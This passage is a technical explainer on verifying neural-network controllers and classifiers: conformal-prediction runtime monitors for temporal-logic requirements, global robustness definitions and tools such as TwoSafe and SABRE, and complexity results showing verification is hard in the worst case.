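2. Compute the margin of what actually happened and subtract it from the predicted one. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the K errors and take the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest as the threshold C, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. In a new run, subtract C from the predicted margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true margin is no smaller than the result.

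With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. The new run's error brings the total to 100, and if all the runs come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds C only if it is among the five largest, which has a 5% chance.

Suppose C is 4 metres for the cruise control rule. If the forecast has a margin of 11 metres, the lower bound on the true margin is 7 metres, so the monitor reports that the rule will hold. If the forecast has a margin of 3 metres, the lower bound is −1 metre, so the result is inconclusive.

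The argument requires no assumptions about the network. A poor predictor has larger errors and therefore a larger C, which makes the monitor less useful, but the 95% guarantee still holds. Changing the formula requires computing new margins and a new threshold, but not retraining the network.

### How many calibration runs does it take?

If the rank in step 3 exceeds K, no error has that rank, and the threshold C is infinite. For δ = 0.05, C is finite only if K is at least 19. When K = 19, C is the largest of the 19 errors.

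Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the error of the forecast state at each future step and then computes the worst STL margin within those bounds. This shows which part of the formula is at risk and when. But all the bounds have to hold at once, so the method uses a union bound, which divides the permitted failure rate among the steps.

Dividing 0.05 evenly among 20 steps gives 0.0025 per step. The rank (K + 1) × 0.9975 is at most K only if K is at least 399, so with 398 runs every threshold is infinite. With 399 runs, the rank is exactly 399, and each step's threshold is the largest error seen at that step.

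*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the division by scoring each run by its largest error over all steps. Nineteen runs are then enough for a finite threshold, regardless of the number of steps. The drawback is that the bound is equally wide at every step, even though forecasts are usually more accurate for the near future.

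### The F-16 and self-driving experiments

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. They used 1,520 runs to train an LSTM that forecasts altitude, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. The formula required the altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for 200 steps, or two seconds. They set δ to 0.05.

With the direct method, the error was at most C in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the intended 95. The indirect method gave more conservative margins. With 200 steps, its rank is 5,680 of 5,680, so it used the largest calibration error at every step.

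The second experiment used two neural lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. One imitated expert driving, and the other used a barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. Each had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs on a long left turn. Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct method because they had too few calibration runs for the indirect one, which can cover at most ten steps with 200 runs at δ = 0.05.

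| Requirement | Controller | Error at most C, of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds, stay within 2.25 of the lane centre | Imitation | 95 |
| Same | Barrier function | 95 |
| After drifting 1.25 or more, return within 5 seconds and stay within 1.25 for 5 seconds | Imitation | 98 |
| Same | Barrier function | 92 |

A result of 92 is within ordinary chance variation around 95.

They also report that the statement "if the predicted margin is above C, the formula holds" was true in 98% to 100% of test runs. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the statement is automatically true of any run with a predicted margin below C, so a monitor that never reported success would score 100%.

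### What the 95% refers to

The 95% guarantee is an average over runs like the calibration runs. If 5% of runs take place in fog, the threshold could hold in every clear run and fail in every foggy one, and the guarantee would still be met. It doesn't cover worst-case inputs, because someone who controls the conditions could make every run foggy. Smoothing gives a guarantee for every small change to one observed track, but it doesn't establish what the pedestrian will do.

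The 95% guarantee also does not apply separately to the runs that the monitor approves. At most 5% of all runs can be approved and still violate the formula, so if the monitor approves only 10% of runs, up to half of those could violate it.

The average is also taken over the random choice of calibration runs. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, distinguish this average guarantee from one for the particular set of runs an engineer has collected. With K = 99 and the 95th error as the threshold, about one calibration set in forty gives a true success rate below 90%.

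Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a correction that makes the guarantee hold for most calibration sets. It reduces the permitted failure rate δ by √(ln(1/β) / 2K), where K is the size of the calibration set and β is the chance of drawing a set for which the guarantee fails. For δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the reduced rate is positive only when K is at least 922.

### When deployment differs from calibration

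Calibration runs often come from a simulator, and real systems behave differently. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume a known limit ε on the statistical distance between simulated and real runs. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the total variation distance is at most 0.03, a threshold that succeeds in 98% of simulated runs succeeds in at least 95% of real ones. Calibrating at 98% takes at least 49 runs, compared with 19 at 95%. If ε is 0.05 or more, no finite threshold obtained this way can guarantee success in 95% of real runs.

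*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that only the adjusted threshold reached the 80% target in an experiment. Choosing ε is difficult because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, it is often not known exactly. They treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. If the real distance is larger than the chosen ε, the stated probability may be wrong.

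### When the forecast changes the future

A planner that acts on a forecast can itself cause a distribution shift. Suppose a car stays at least a safety distance plus an extra margin r, set by calibration, from a pedestrian's forecast path. When r changes, the car drives differently and the pedestrian may react differently, so the earlier calibration runs no longer represent the situation. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift.

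Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the plan in rounds. They start with an r large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres. They drive with the resulting plan and record how pedestrians behave. They then calibrate on the new runs and add an allowance for how much the next plan could change the pedestrians' paths. If the calibrated error is 1.2 metres and the allowance is 0.3 metres, the next r is 1.5 metres.

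The allowance is a constant times the size of the change in the plan. This requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react and assumes that a small change in the car's driving changes a pedestrian's path only slightly. That assumption is doubtful at a crossing, where a slightly slower car may lead someone to step into the road instead of waiting.

Other methods weaken the guarantee instead. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several of them. One guarantees that repeated recalibration stabilizes under certain conditions, but not that the bounds hold after each update. Another, AdaptNC, adjusts its thresholds during operation and controls only the long-run average failure rate, so failures can cluster as long as enough successes offset them.

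## What would it mean for a network to be robust everywhere, and how is it checked?

A controller's actions help determine its next inputs, so nobody can list those inputs in advance. A proof that a car's controller responds smoothly near a thousand recorded inputs is of little use once the car reaches a situation unlike any of them. Global robustness covers every input in the permitted region, but no useful classifier can satisfy its most obvious definition, and the definitions a network can satisfy are much harder to check than local robustness.

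### Why proofs at test points leave gaps

Suppose a controller has five inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1, and a verifier proves local robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each. One proof covers a box 0.02 wide in every direction, about three billionths (0.02⁵) of the input region. A million proofs would cover at most about 0.3% of it. Each check also takes time, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, consider running very large numbers of them impractical.

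The proofs place no limit on what the network does between the boxes. With a single input x, the expression

100 · [ReLU(x − 0.14) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.15) + ReLU(x − 0.16)]

is zero except between 0.14 and 0.16, where it rises to 1 and falls back. Adding these three neurons to a network changes nothing within 0.01 of the test points 0.1 and 0.2, so any local proof at those points remains valid. With a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, the output at 0.15 would shift by 100 and the proofs would still hold.

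### Why the obvious definition fails

The simplest global property extends local robustness to every pair of inputs:

if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(y), for all x and y in the input region.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that requiring robustness at every input forces a network to give the same answer for all inputs. Suppose the region is a box and the network assigns different classes to two inputs a and b. The straight line from a to b stays inside the box and can be divided into steps no longer than ε. If the network were robust everywhere, the class would not change across any step, so a and b would have the same class, which is a contradiction.

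The argument works for any ε above zero and any connected region, because short steps can link any two points in such a region. A classifier with at least two classes therefore has decision boundaries, and at every boundary there are pairs of inputs that are arbitrarily close together but have different classes.

### Definitions that a useful network can satisfy

One solution is to limit how much the output changes instead of requiring it to stay the same. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network N (ε, δ)-globally robust in one of its outputs if

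|N(x) − N(y)| ≤ δ for all x and y in the region with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε.

This definition suits controllers such as the cruise control example given by Fukuda and colleagues, where similar readings should lead to similar commands. The two-neuron network from earlier, with y = 2·x1 if x1 ≥ x2 and y = x1 + x2 otherwise, satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. A related condition requires that, for every pair of inputs, the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, which is 2 in this example but hard to compute for large networks.

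A bound on how much a classifier's scores can change guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if the highest score has a large enough lead. If no score can change by more than δ, the class can change only where that lead is 2δ or less.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore exempt inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. They measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all of them. The largest of these numbers is the confidence. For a threshold τ, their property is:

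if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(y).

The step-by-step argument no longer rules this out, because the path from a to b can cross a band of low-confidence inputs.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues named this the asymmetric property because it requires a confident prediction only for x. They introduced a symmetric version that also requires conf(y) > τ, so it forbids only pairs in which the network confidently assigns x and y to different classes.

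They separate the two with a network that has one input x and gives scores of x to class A and 0 to class B. It chooses A when x ≥ 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is above ln 3 ≈ 1.10 or below −1.10. Take τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5:

- Confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.20 apart, so the symmetric property holds.
- The input 1.1 is in class A with confidence just above 0.75, and −0.4 is exactly 1.5 away but in class B with confidence 0.60. The asymmetric property fails.

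In this network, the symmetric property tolerates changes twice as large as the asymmetric one. More generally, on a box, the asymmetric property for ε implies the symmetric property for 2ε. If two confident inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both, so both must have the same class as the midpoint.

The symmetric version makes sense if low confidence triggers a safe response. Athavale and colleagues suggest a warning that prompts a person to intervene. A controller that acts ten times a second would need an automatic fallback instead, because the plant keeps moving while a person decides.

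### Why comparing two runs is harder than bounding one

In a local robustness check, the reference input and its class are fixed, so a single other input with a different class refutes the property. A global check fixes neither input. Boetius and Leue explain that a counterexample must then be a pair of inputs, because one output can't show a violation.

Hyperproperties relate several runs of the same system, and those that relate two runs are often called two-safety properties. A run here is one pass through the network. Another example is monotonicity, which for cruise control could mean that a larger gap never leads to harder braking if the other inputs stay the same.

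Boetius and Leue turn checking such a property into a standard verification problem on one larger network. A small network at the front produces two nearby inputs, two copies of the original network process them, and a small network at the end compares the outputs. General-purpose verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can then check the larger network. The construction resembles Hashemi and colleagues' method of attaching a formula to a controller.

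The computation required can grow sharply. If one copy has k unstable neurons, two copies have 2k, so the worst-case number of cases rises from 2^k to 2^(2k). With k = 10, that is about a million instead of 1,024. k is also larger than in a local check because the inputs range over a wide region. In one experiment by Fukuda and colleagues, two copies of a digit classifier had 2,068 neurons in total. On average, 17 were unstable when an eighth of the input dimensions varied, and 406 were unstable when all the dimensions varied.

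The 2024 tool by Athavale and colleagues duplicates the network and passes the result to Marabou. For a small network that rates credit applicants, it proved the asymmetric property at a confidence threshold of 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7. The same method can check fairness by comparing two people who differ in a sensitive attribute. On a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the tool proved that ethnicity does not change the class when confidence is above 0.999, and found a counterexample at a confidence of 0.969.

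Marabou accepts only piecewise linear functions, so the tool approximates softmax. With n classes, the approximation can understate confidence by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small term. The fraction is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To prove a property for confidence above 0.9 with five classes, the tool would have to check inputs with an approximate confidence as low as 0.57, and many of the violations it finds there may be false alarms.

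### Tracking the difference between two runs

A verifier that bounds the two copies separately ignores that their inputs are close together. TwoSafe, the 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, instead carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each run and one for the difference between them. All three share a set of generators, so the verifier can track how they are related.

The starting zonotopes must describe exactly the permitted pairs. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, several natural choices fail. In the table, p, s and s′ are independent factors between −1 and 1.

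| Input to the first run | Input to the second run | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p | The inputs are always equal, so a proof would be unsound |
| 0.5 + 0.5s | 0.5 + 0.5s′ | The inputs can differ by 1 instead of 0.1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.1s | The second input can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1 |

A differential halo zonotope combines a shared generator with a small separate one for each run:

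- first input: 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s
- second input: 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s′
- difference: 0.05s − 0.05s′

The shared factor p sets a common base point, and s and s′ each move one of the two inputs up to 0.05 away from it. Both inputs stay between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that this form produces every permitted pair and no others. If the network has several inputs, each gets its own three generators.

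The verifier can apply a layer's weighted sums to all three zonotopes exactly. Tracking the difference becomes useful at an unstable neuron, such as the second neuron in the two-neuron network, which computes ReLU(x1 − x2). For each run separately, a verifier can replace this ReLU with half the neuron's input plus an error term of 0.25 + 0.25e, as in the single-pass example, but the two runs need separate error factors, e and e′. Subtracting one expression from the other then leaves an uncertainty of ±0.5, even when the two inputs are identical.

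Bounding the difference directly avoids this. If the neuron's two inputs differ by t, its outputs differ by between 0 and t. Here t lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the output difference is within 0.1 of t/2. The table shows the effect on the final output y.

| How the verifier bounds the change in y | Bound for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Separate output ranges for the two runs | ±2.5 |
| Subtracting the two runs' zonotopes | ±0.7 |
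| Tracking the difference | ±0.3 |
| True largest change | ±0.2 |

For a classifier, TwoSafe finishes by solving linear programs. For each pair of different classes j and k, it checks whether the zonotopes contain a case in which the first run confidently predicts j and the second confidently predicts k. If no pair has such a case, the property holds. Confidence above τ implies that the predicted class's score leads every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so the linear programs use this lead as their condition. The lead is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9 and 4.6 for τ = 0.99. Setting the second run's required lead to zero gives the asymmetric property.

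With more than two classes, the condition also admits some less confident inputs. For instance, a class that leads four equally scored classes by 2.2 has a confidence of only 0.69. These inputs can cause false alarms, but the proofs remain sound.

### How splitting can miss pairs

If a proof attempt fails, the verifier can split the problem, but it can't simply cut the input region in half and check each half separately. If it cut the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5, for example, it would miss a violation involving the pair 0.48 and 0.52.

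TwoSafe splits generators instead. Splitting p at zero gives one case with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1. Every permitted pair belongs to at least one case, but the cases overlap, so the verifier checks some pairs twice.

Another solution is to use several overlapping grids. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a MATLAB example, divides each of the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network into 12 slices, giving 248,832 boxes. To cover pairs that straddle a cut, it proposes additional grids shifted by half a box. If two values of one input are less than half a box apart, either the original or the shifted grid has them in the same slice. Covering all five inputs requires every combination of shifted and unshifted directions, or 2⁵ = 32 grids.

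MathWorks proved that the advice stays the same throughout 35.5% of the boxes in the original grid. The advice in all of these boxes is "clear of conflict", so it proved nothing about inputs for which the network tells the pilot to turn. Smaller boxes would help, but halving every side multiplies their number by 32, and any box that contains a decision boundary will still fail.

### What TwoSafe has proved

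Athavale and colleagues state that the 2024 tool had been tested on networks of at most 15 ReLU neurons. They ran both tools on four networks, with a two-hour time limit. The table shows some of TwoSafe's results, with times in seconds.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 | proved, 2.0 |
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 |
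| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 | proved, 38 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 | proved, 6,355 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 | proved, 146 |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 | proved, 11 |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 |
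| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 |

The 2024 tool proved only the bar exam properties. On the other networks, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. TwoSafe's symmetric counterexample for HAR also disproves the asymmetric property in the same row, because a counterexample in which the network is confident on both inputs violates both properties.

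A higher threshold generally makes the check faster because it exempts more inputs. For the symmetric property on ACAS Xu, TwoSafe needed 168,798 splits at τ = 0.6 and 2,838 at τ = 0.99.

HAR has more inputs and neurons than ACAS Xu, but TwoSafe proved its asymmetric property at ε = 0.001 in about 1.4 seconds for most thresholds, without splitting. Network size alone does not explain the times. HAR's developers trained it with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many weights to zero. Athavale and colleagues did not test how much this contributed to the short times.

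The ACAS Xu result covers only about one five-thousandth of the full input region that MathWorks uses. With the networks' standard scaling, it covers situations in which the other aircraft is at least about 55,900 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The value ε = 0.001 corresponds to about 60 feet of distance and a third of a degree of angle.

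The ACAS Xu proofs may also be vacuous, because the property holds automatically if no input in the box reaches the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues looked for confident inputs by running the networks on the centres of the zonotopes, and found some for every network except ACAS Xu.

### Branch and bound on differences

In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues presented SABRE, which checks the (ε, δ) property. It also tracks the difference at each neuron, but it splits on the sign of that difference rather than on the sign of the neuron's input in one run.

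In the two-neuron network, the tracked bound on the change in y was ±0.3. If t is the difference between the second neuron's inputs in the two runs, splitting on the sign of t confines the output difference to the range from 0 to t in each case, with no error term. The bound on the change in y becomes ±0.2, which is exact. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 in one run would leave the bound at ±0.3, because the neuron could still be unstable in the other run.

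SABRE uses a quick estimate to choose the neuron whose split should tighten the final bound most. Fukuda and colleagues first ran RaVeN, an existing method without splitting, on 817 problems, then applied different kinds of splitting to those it left undecided. The table gives the better of two methods for splitting individual neurons.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved without splitting | Added by splitting individual neurons | Added by splitting differences |
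|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. Splitting individual neurons worked better on CIFAR, mainly at the smallest ε, where it solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. At the largest ε, SABRE solved 8 and neuron splitting solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute neuron splitting's overall advantage on CIFAR to the network's many unstable neurons, because each split on a small difference then has little effect.

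SABRE is incomplete because fixing the sign of every difference does not make the network linear, as a neuron can still be on or off in either run. The image problems are also not global in the full sense, since their input regions are boxes around individual images, in which each pixel can vary by at most 12/256 of its range.

### Is softmax confidence a good measure of certainty?

Both confidence-based properties depend on the confidence the network computes, and rescaling the scores can change it without changing any decision. In the one-input example, suppose x lies between −5 and 5. Dividing both scores by 10 lowers the highest confidence to 0.62, so at τ = 0.75 both properties hold for every ε because no input reaches the threshold. Multiplying the scores by 10 instead raises the confidence above τ whenever x is more than 0.11 from zero, and the symmetric property then fails for any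 ε above 0.22.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a network with low confidence can be vacuously safe. They argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that other research aims to improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. But calibration is an average over data, so a network can be well calibrated overall and still be confidently wrong on unusual inputs. A proof at a confidence threshold of τ = 0.9 is therefore more informative if it is reported with the share of realistic inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds that threshold.

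Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the winning score's lead and compute the smallest lead at which a classifier is globally robust. Rescaling all the scores rescales this minimum too, so the guarantee still covers the same inputs. Their tool, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper bounds on this minimum. After at most three hours, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. They tested VHAGaR on convolutional image classifiers, so the limit of 15 neurons applies to the 2024 softmax-based tool, not to all earlier work on global robustness.

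In one test, VHAGaR found the exact lead above which blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the centre of an image can never turn a "2" into a "3". Estimates from sampled images were about a third of the true value, because sampling missed the worst cases.

VHAGaR's guarantee covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, so it may require the classifier's top class to have a larger lead than real photographs alone would require. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that restricting the property to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. For a controller with a few physical inputs, such as distance and speed, engineers can state the permitted ranges. But those ranges may include combinations that the closed loop never reaches, and a violation at one of them would make the global property fail without endangering any actual run.

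## Is the difficulty built into the problem, or could better tools remove it?

Some of the difficulty is built into the problem. Under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, no complete verifier can handle every network in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size), even if the networks have few inputs or only one hidden layer. But these results concern the worst case, and current tools can determine whether a specification holds for many of the networks that engineers train.

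### How a network can encode a logic puzzle

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because ReLUs can represent yes-or-no choices. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three statements with "or", such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false".

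Soltanalian encodes each clause with four neurons. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, so "C is false" has the value 1 − C. Three of the neurons each compute ReLU(v − 1/2), where v is the value of one of the clause's three statements. The fourth computes ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3). The output adds 2/3 of each of the first three results and subtracts the fourth.

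| True statements in the clause | First three neurons | Fourth neuron | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A satisfied clause therefore adds 1/3 and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. The inputs can also be fractions, but Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With 100 clauses, the maximum output is 33⅓ if the puzzle has a solution and at most 33 if it has none. A verifier that decides whether the output of this 400-neuron network can exceed 33 therefore also decides whether the puzzle has a solution.

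Any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into 3-SAT, including many scheduling and routing problems. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all of those problems quickly too. Most researchers doubt that such a verifier exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. A complete algorithm does exist for verifying networks, although it may take too long, whereas no algorithm can always give the right answer for LTL formulas without a time limit.

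### Do few inputs or few layers help?

The encoding above needs an input for every variable, but many controllers have only a few inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study how the running time depends on the number of inputs d, the number of neurons per hidden layer n, and the number of layers ℓ. They include the output layer in ℓ, so a network with six hidden layers has ℓ = 7.

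The straightforward algorithm lists every region of the input space in which the network is linear. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, and 50 lines cut the plane into at most 1,276 pieces. Each later layer cuts the pieces further. A linear program then checks the property on each final piece. The number of pieces is at most about n^((ℓ−1)d), which is also roughly the running time.

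For a network with d inputs and n neurons, a better algorithm might need something like 2^d × n² steps instead of n^d. With five inputs and 300 neurons, that would be about 3 million steps instead of 2.4 trillion. Froese and colleagues rule out this kind of improvement, under standard assumptions, even for networks with one hidden layer.

The proof translates a problem about choosing compatible people into a network. Suppose a committee needs one member from each of three departments, and every two members must have worked together before. The candidates are numbered 1 and 2 in the first department, 4 and 8 in the second, and 13 and 21 in the third. The network has one input for each department, and setting an input to a candidate's number selects that candidate.

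Three neurons can produce a narrow spike, like the one that defeated local proofs at test points in the previous section. The network has a spike of height 1 at each candidate's number, and another for each pair who have worked together, at the sum of their numbers. No two pairs have the same sum, so a sum of 10 can only mean candidates 2 and 8. A valid committee triggers three candidate spikes and three pair spikes, for an output of 6. If no valid committee exists, the output never exceeds 5.

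The number of inputs equals the number of departments, regardless of the number of candidates. An algorithm that quickly handled networks with few inputs would therefore also quickly find small committees in a company of any size. Researchers consider it very unlikely that such an algorithm exists.

A deep network can be hard to verify even if it has only one input, because a single number can encode several choices. For example, 482 can stand for the choices 4, 8 and 2, and successive layers can extract one digit at a time. Adding choices then requires more layers instead of more inputs.

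The claim that listing the regions is essentially optimal rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. If this is true, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows substantially more slowly than (ℓ−1)d. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent could shrink by a constant factor. That would matter a great deal in practice, since halving the exponent would turn 10^50 steps into 10^25.

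### Why tools succeed where the formula predicts failure

For six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. A more careful count allows at most 2,369,936 pieces per layer, which gives about 2 × 10^38 in total. Listing that many at a billion pieces per second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

ACAS Xu networks have exactly this size, yet three tools in the 2026 competition finished every ACAS Xu check within two minutes. The formula counts regions that could exist, but a verifier can rule out a huge number of them with one bound. Many properties also cover only part of the input space, where most neurons may be stable.

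Reluplex already took advantage of this. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues found that many neurons never needed to be repaired or split, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

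For closed loops, the formula is even less informative. The cruise control network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and acts fifty times, so unrolling the loop gives 250 hidden layers. The two cars together have six state variables. If the plant were linear and we ignored the neurons that carry the state forward, the formula would give 20^1500, or about 10^1951. Yet all four ARCH-COMP tools proved the requirement within four seconds.

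These successes are consistent with the hardness results, which imply only that any given fast method fails on some networks. But the successes don't identify a class of networks that is easy to verify and contains all trained networks. Froese and colleagues note that small weights and few connections per neuron are not enough to make verification easy, because their hard one-hidden-layer networks already have both. They consider it unclear which natural assumptions would help, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

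### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a ReLU network, this is the steepest slope in any of its linear regions. A fast way to compute it would make many global robustness checks unnecessary.

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is hard. They take a network f for which it is hard to tell whether the output is ever positive, and pass its output through one more ReLU. If f is never positive, the new network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the constant is greater than zero. An estimate within any fixed factor distinguishes the two cases, because it must be zero exactly when the constant is zero.

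Safe upper bounds remain easy to compute. In the two-neuron network from earlier, each hidden neuron can double the largest change in the inputs, and the output adds the two neurons, so the constant is at most 4. The true value is 2. The hardness result means no fast method can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true value for every network.

### Do noise and convexity make verification easier?

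Perhaps the hard networks depend on precisely chosen weights that would never occur by accident. Similarly, the simplex method is very slow on specially constructed problems but fast once a little random noise is added to their numbers.

Soltanalian shows that adding noise to the network's weights does not help in the same way here. The proof uses logic puzzles in which either all clauses can be true together or at least a tenth always fail, and telling the two kinds apart is still NP-hard. With 100 clauses, the network's highest output is 33.3 for the first kind and at most 30 for the second. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight is very unlikely to close this gap. The gap and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the puzzle's size, but the gap stays larger. The chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, or about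 0.03% for 64 clauses.

The result assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems quickly. It covers only one small noise level and networks designed to be hard to verify, so it does not predict how long it takes to verify a trained network. Soltanalian also leaves open whether noise helps when the number of inputs is fixed or few neurons are unstable.

Convexity makes some properties easier to verify. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A ReLU network is convex if no weight after the first layer is negative, as in the two-neuron network. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the corners, so evaluating that network at four corners proves that y is at most 2. For a convex network with five inputs, 32 evaluations are enough.

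The Lipschitz constant can still be hard to compute. In a convex network with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of 1, each active neuron adds its vector of input weights to the slope. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any selection of these vectors can produce. In the example, the two neurons contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the longest sum is (2, 0) and the constant is 2. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether the constant reaches a given value is NP-complete for Euclidean length. It also rules out, under a standard assumption, the kind of algorithm that would be fast whenever the number of inputs is small.

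Other ways of measuring the input change are easier. Froese and colleagues show that, for convex networks of any depth:

- If the size of a change is the sum of the changes in all coordinates, only the largest entry of the slope matters. A solver can maximise each entry separately, which takes 2d linear programs.
- If the size of a change is the largest change in any coordinate, as in many robustness definitions, 2^d linear programs are enough. That is 32 for five inputs, but far too many for the 561 inputs of the activity-recognition network above.

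For Euclidean length, an approximate answer is practical when there are few inputs and modest accuracy is enough. Froese and colleagues describe a sampling method whose running time is proportional to (1 + 2/ε)^d for d inputs and a relative error of ε. With five inputs, this factor is about 4 million for an error of 10% and 328 billion for an error of 1%. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, under the same standard assumption, deterministic algorithms cannot avoid some steep growth of this kind, because their running time cannot grow as the same power of 1/ε for every number of inputs.

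### Why convex relaxations stay loose

Intervals, zonotopes and CROWN have a different limitation, in accuracy rather than running time. All three are convex relaxations, which replace the network's exact behaviour with a larger convex set that is easier to compute with. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so it can include points the network never reaches.

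The larger of two inputs can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1. But the best upper line for the ReLU gives a bound of x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs gets exact bounds on every box from a relaxation that treats each neuron separately, so rewriting the network can't solve this.

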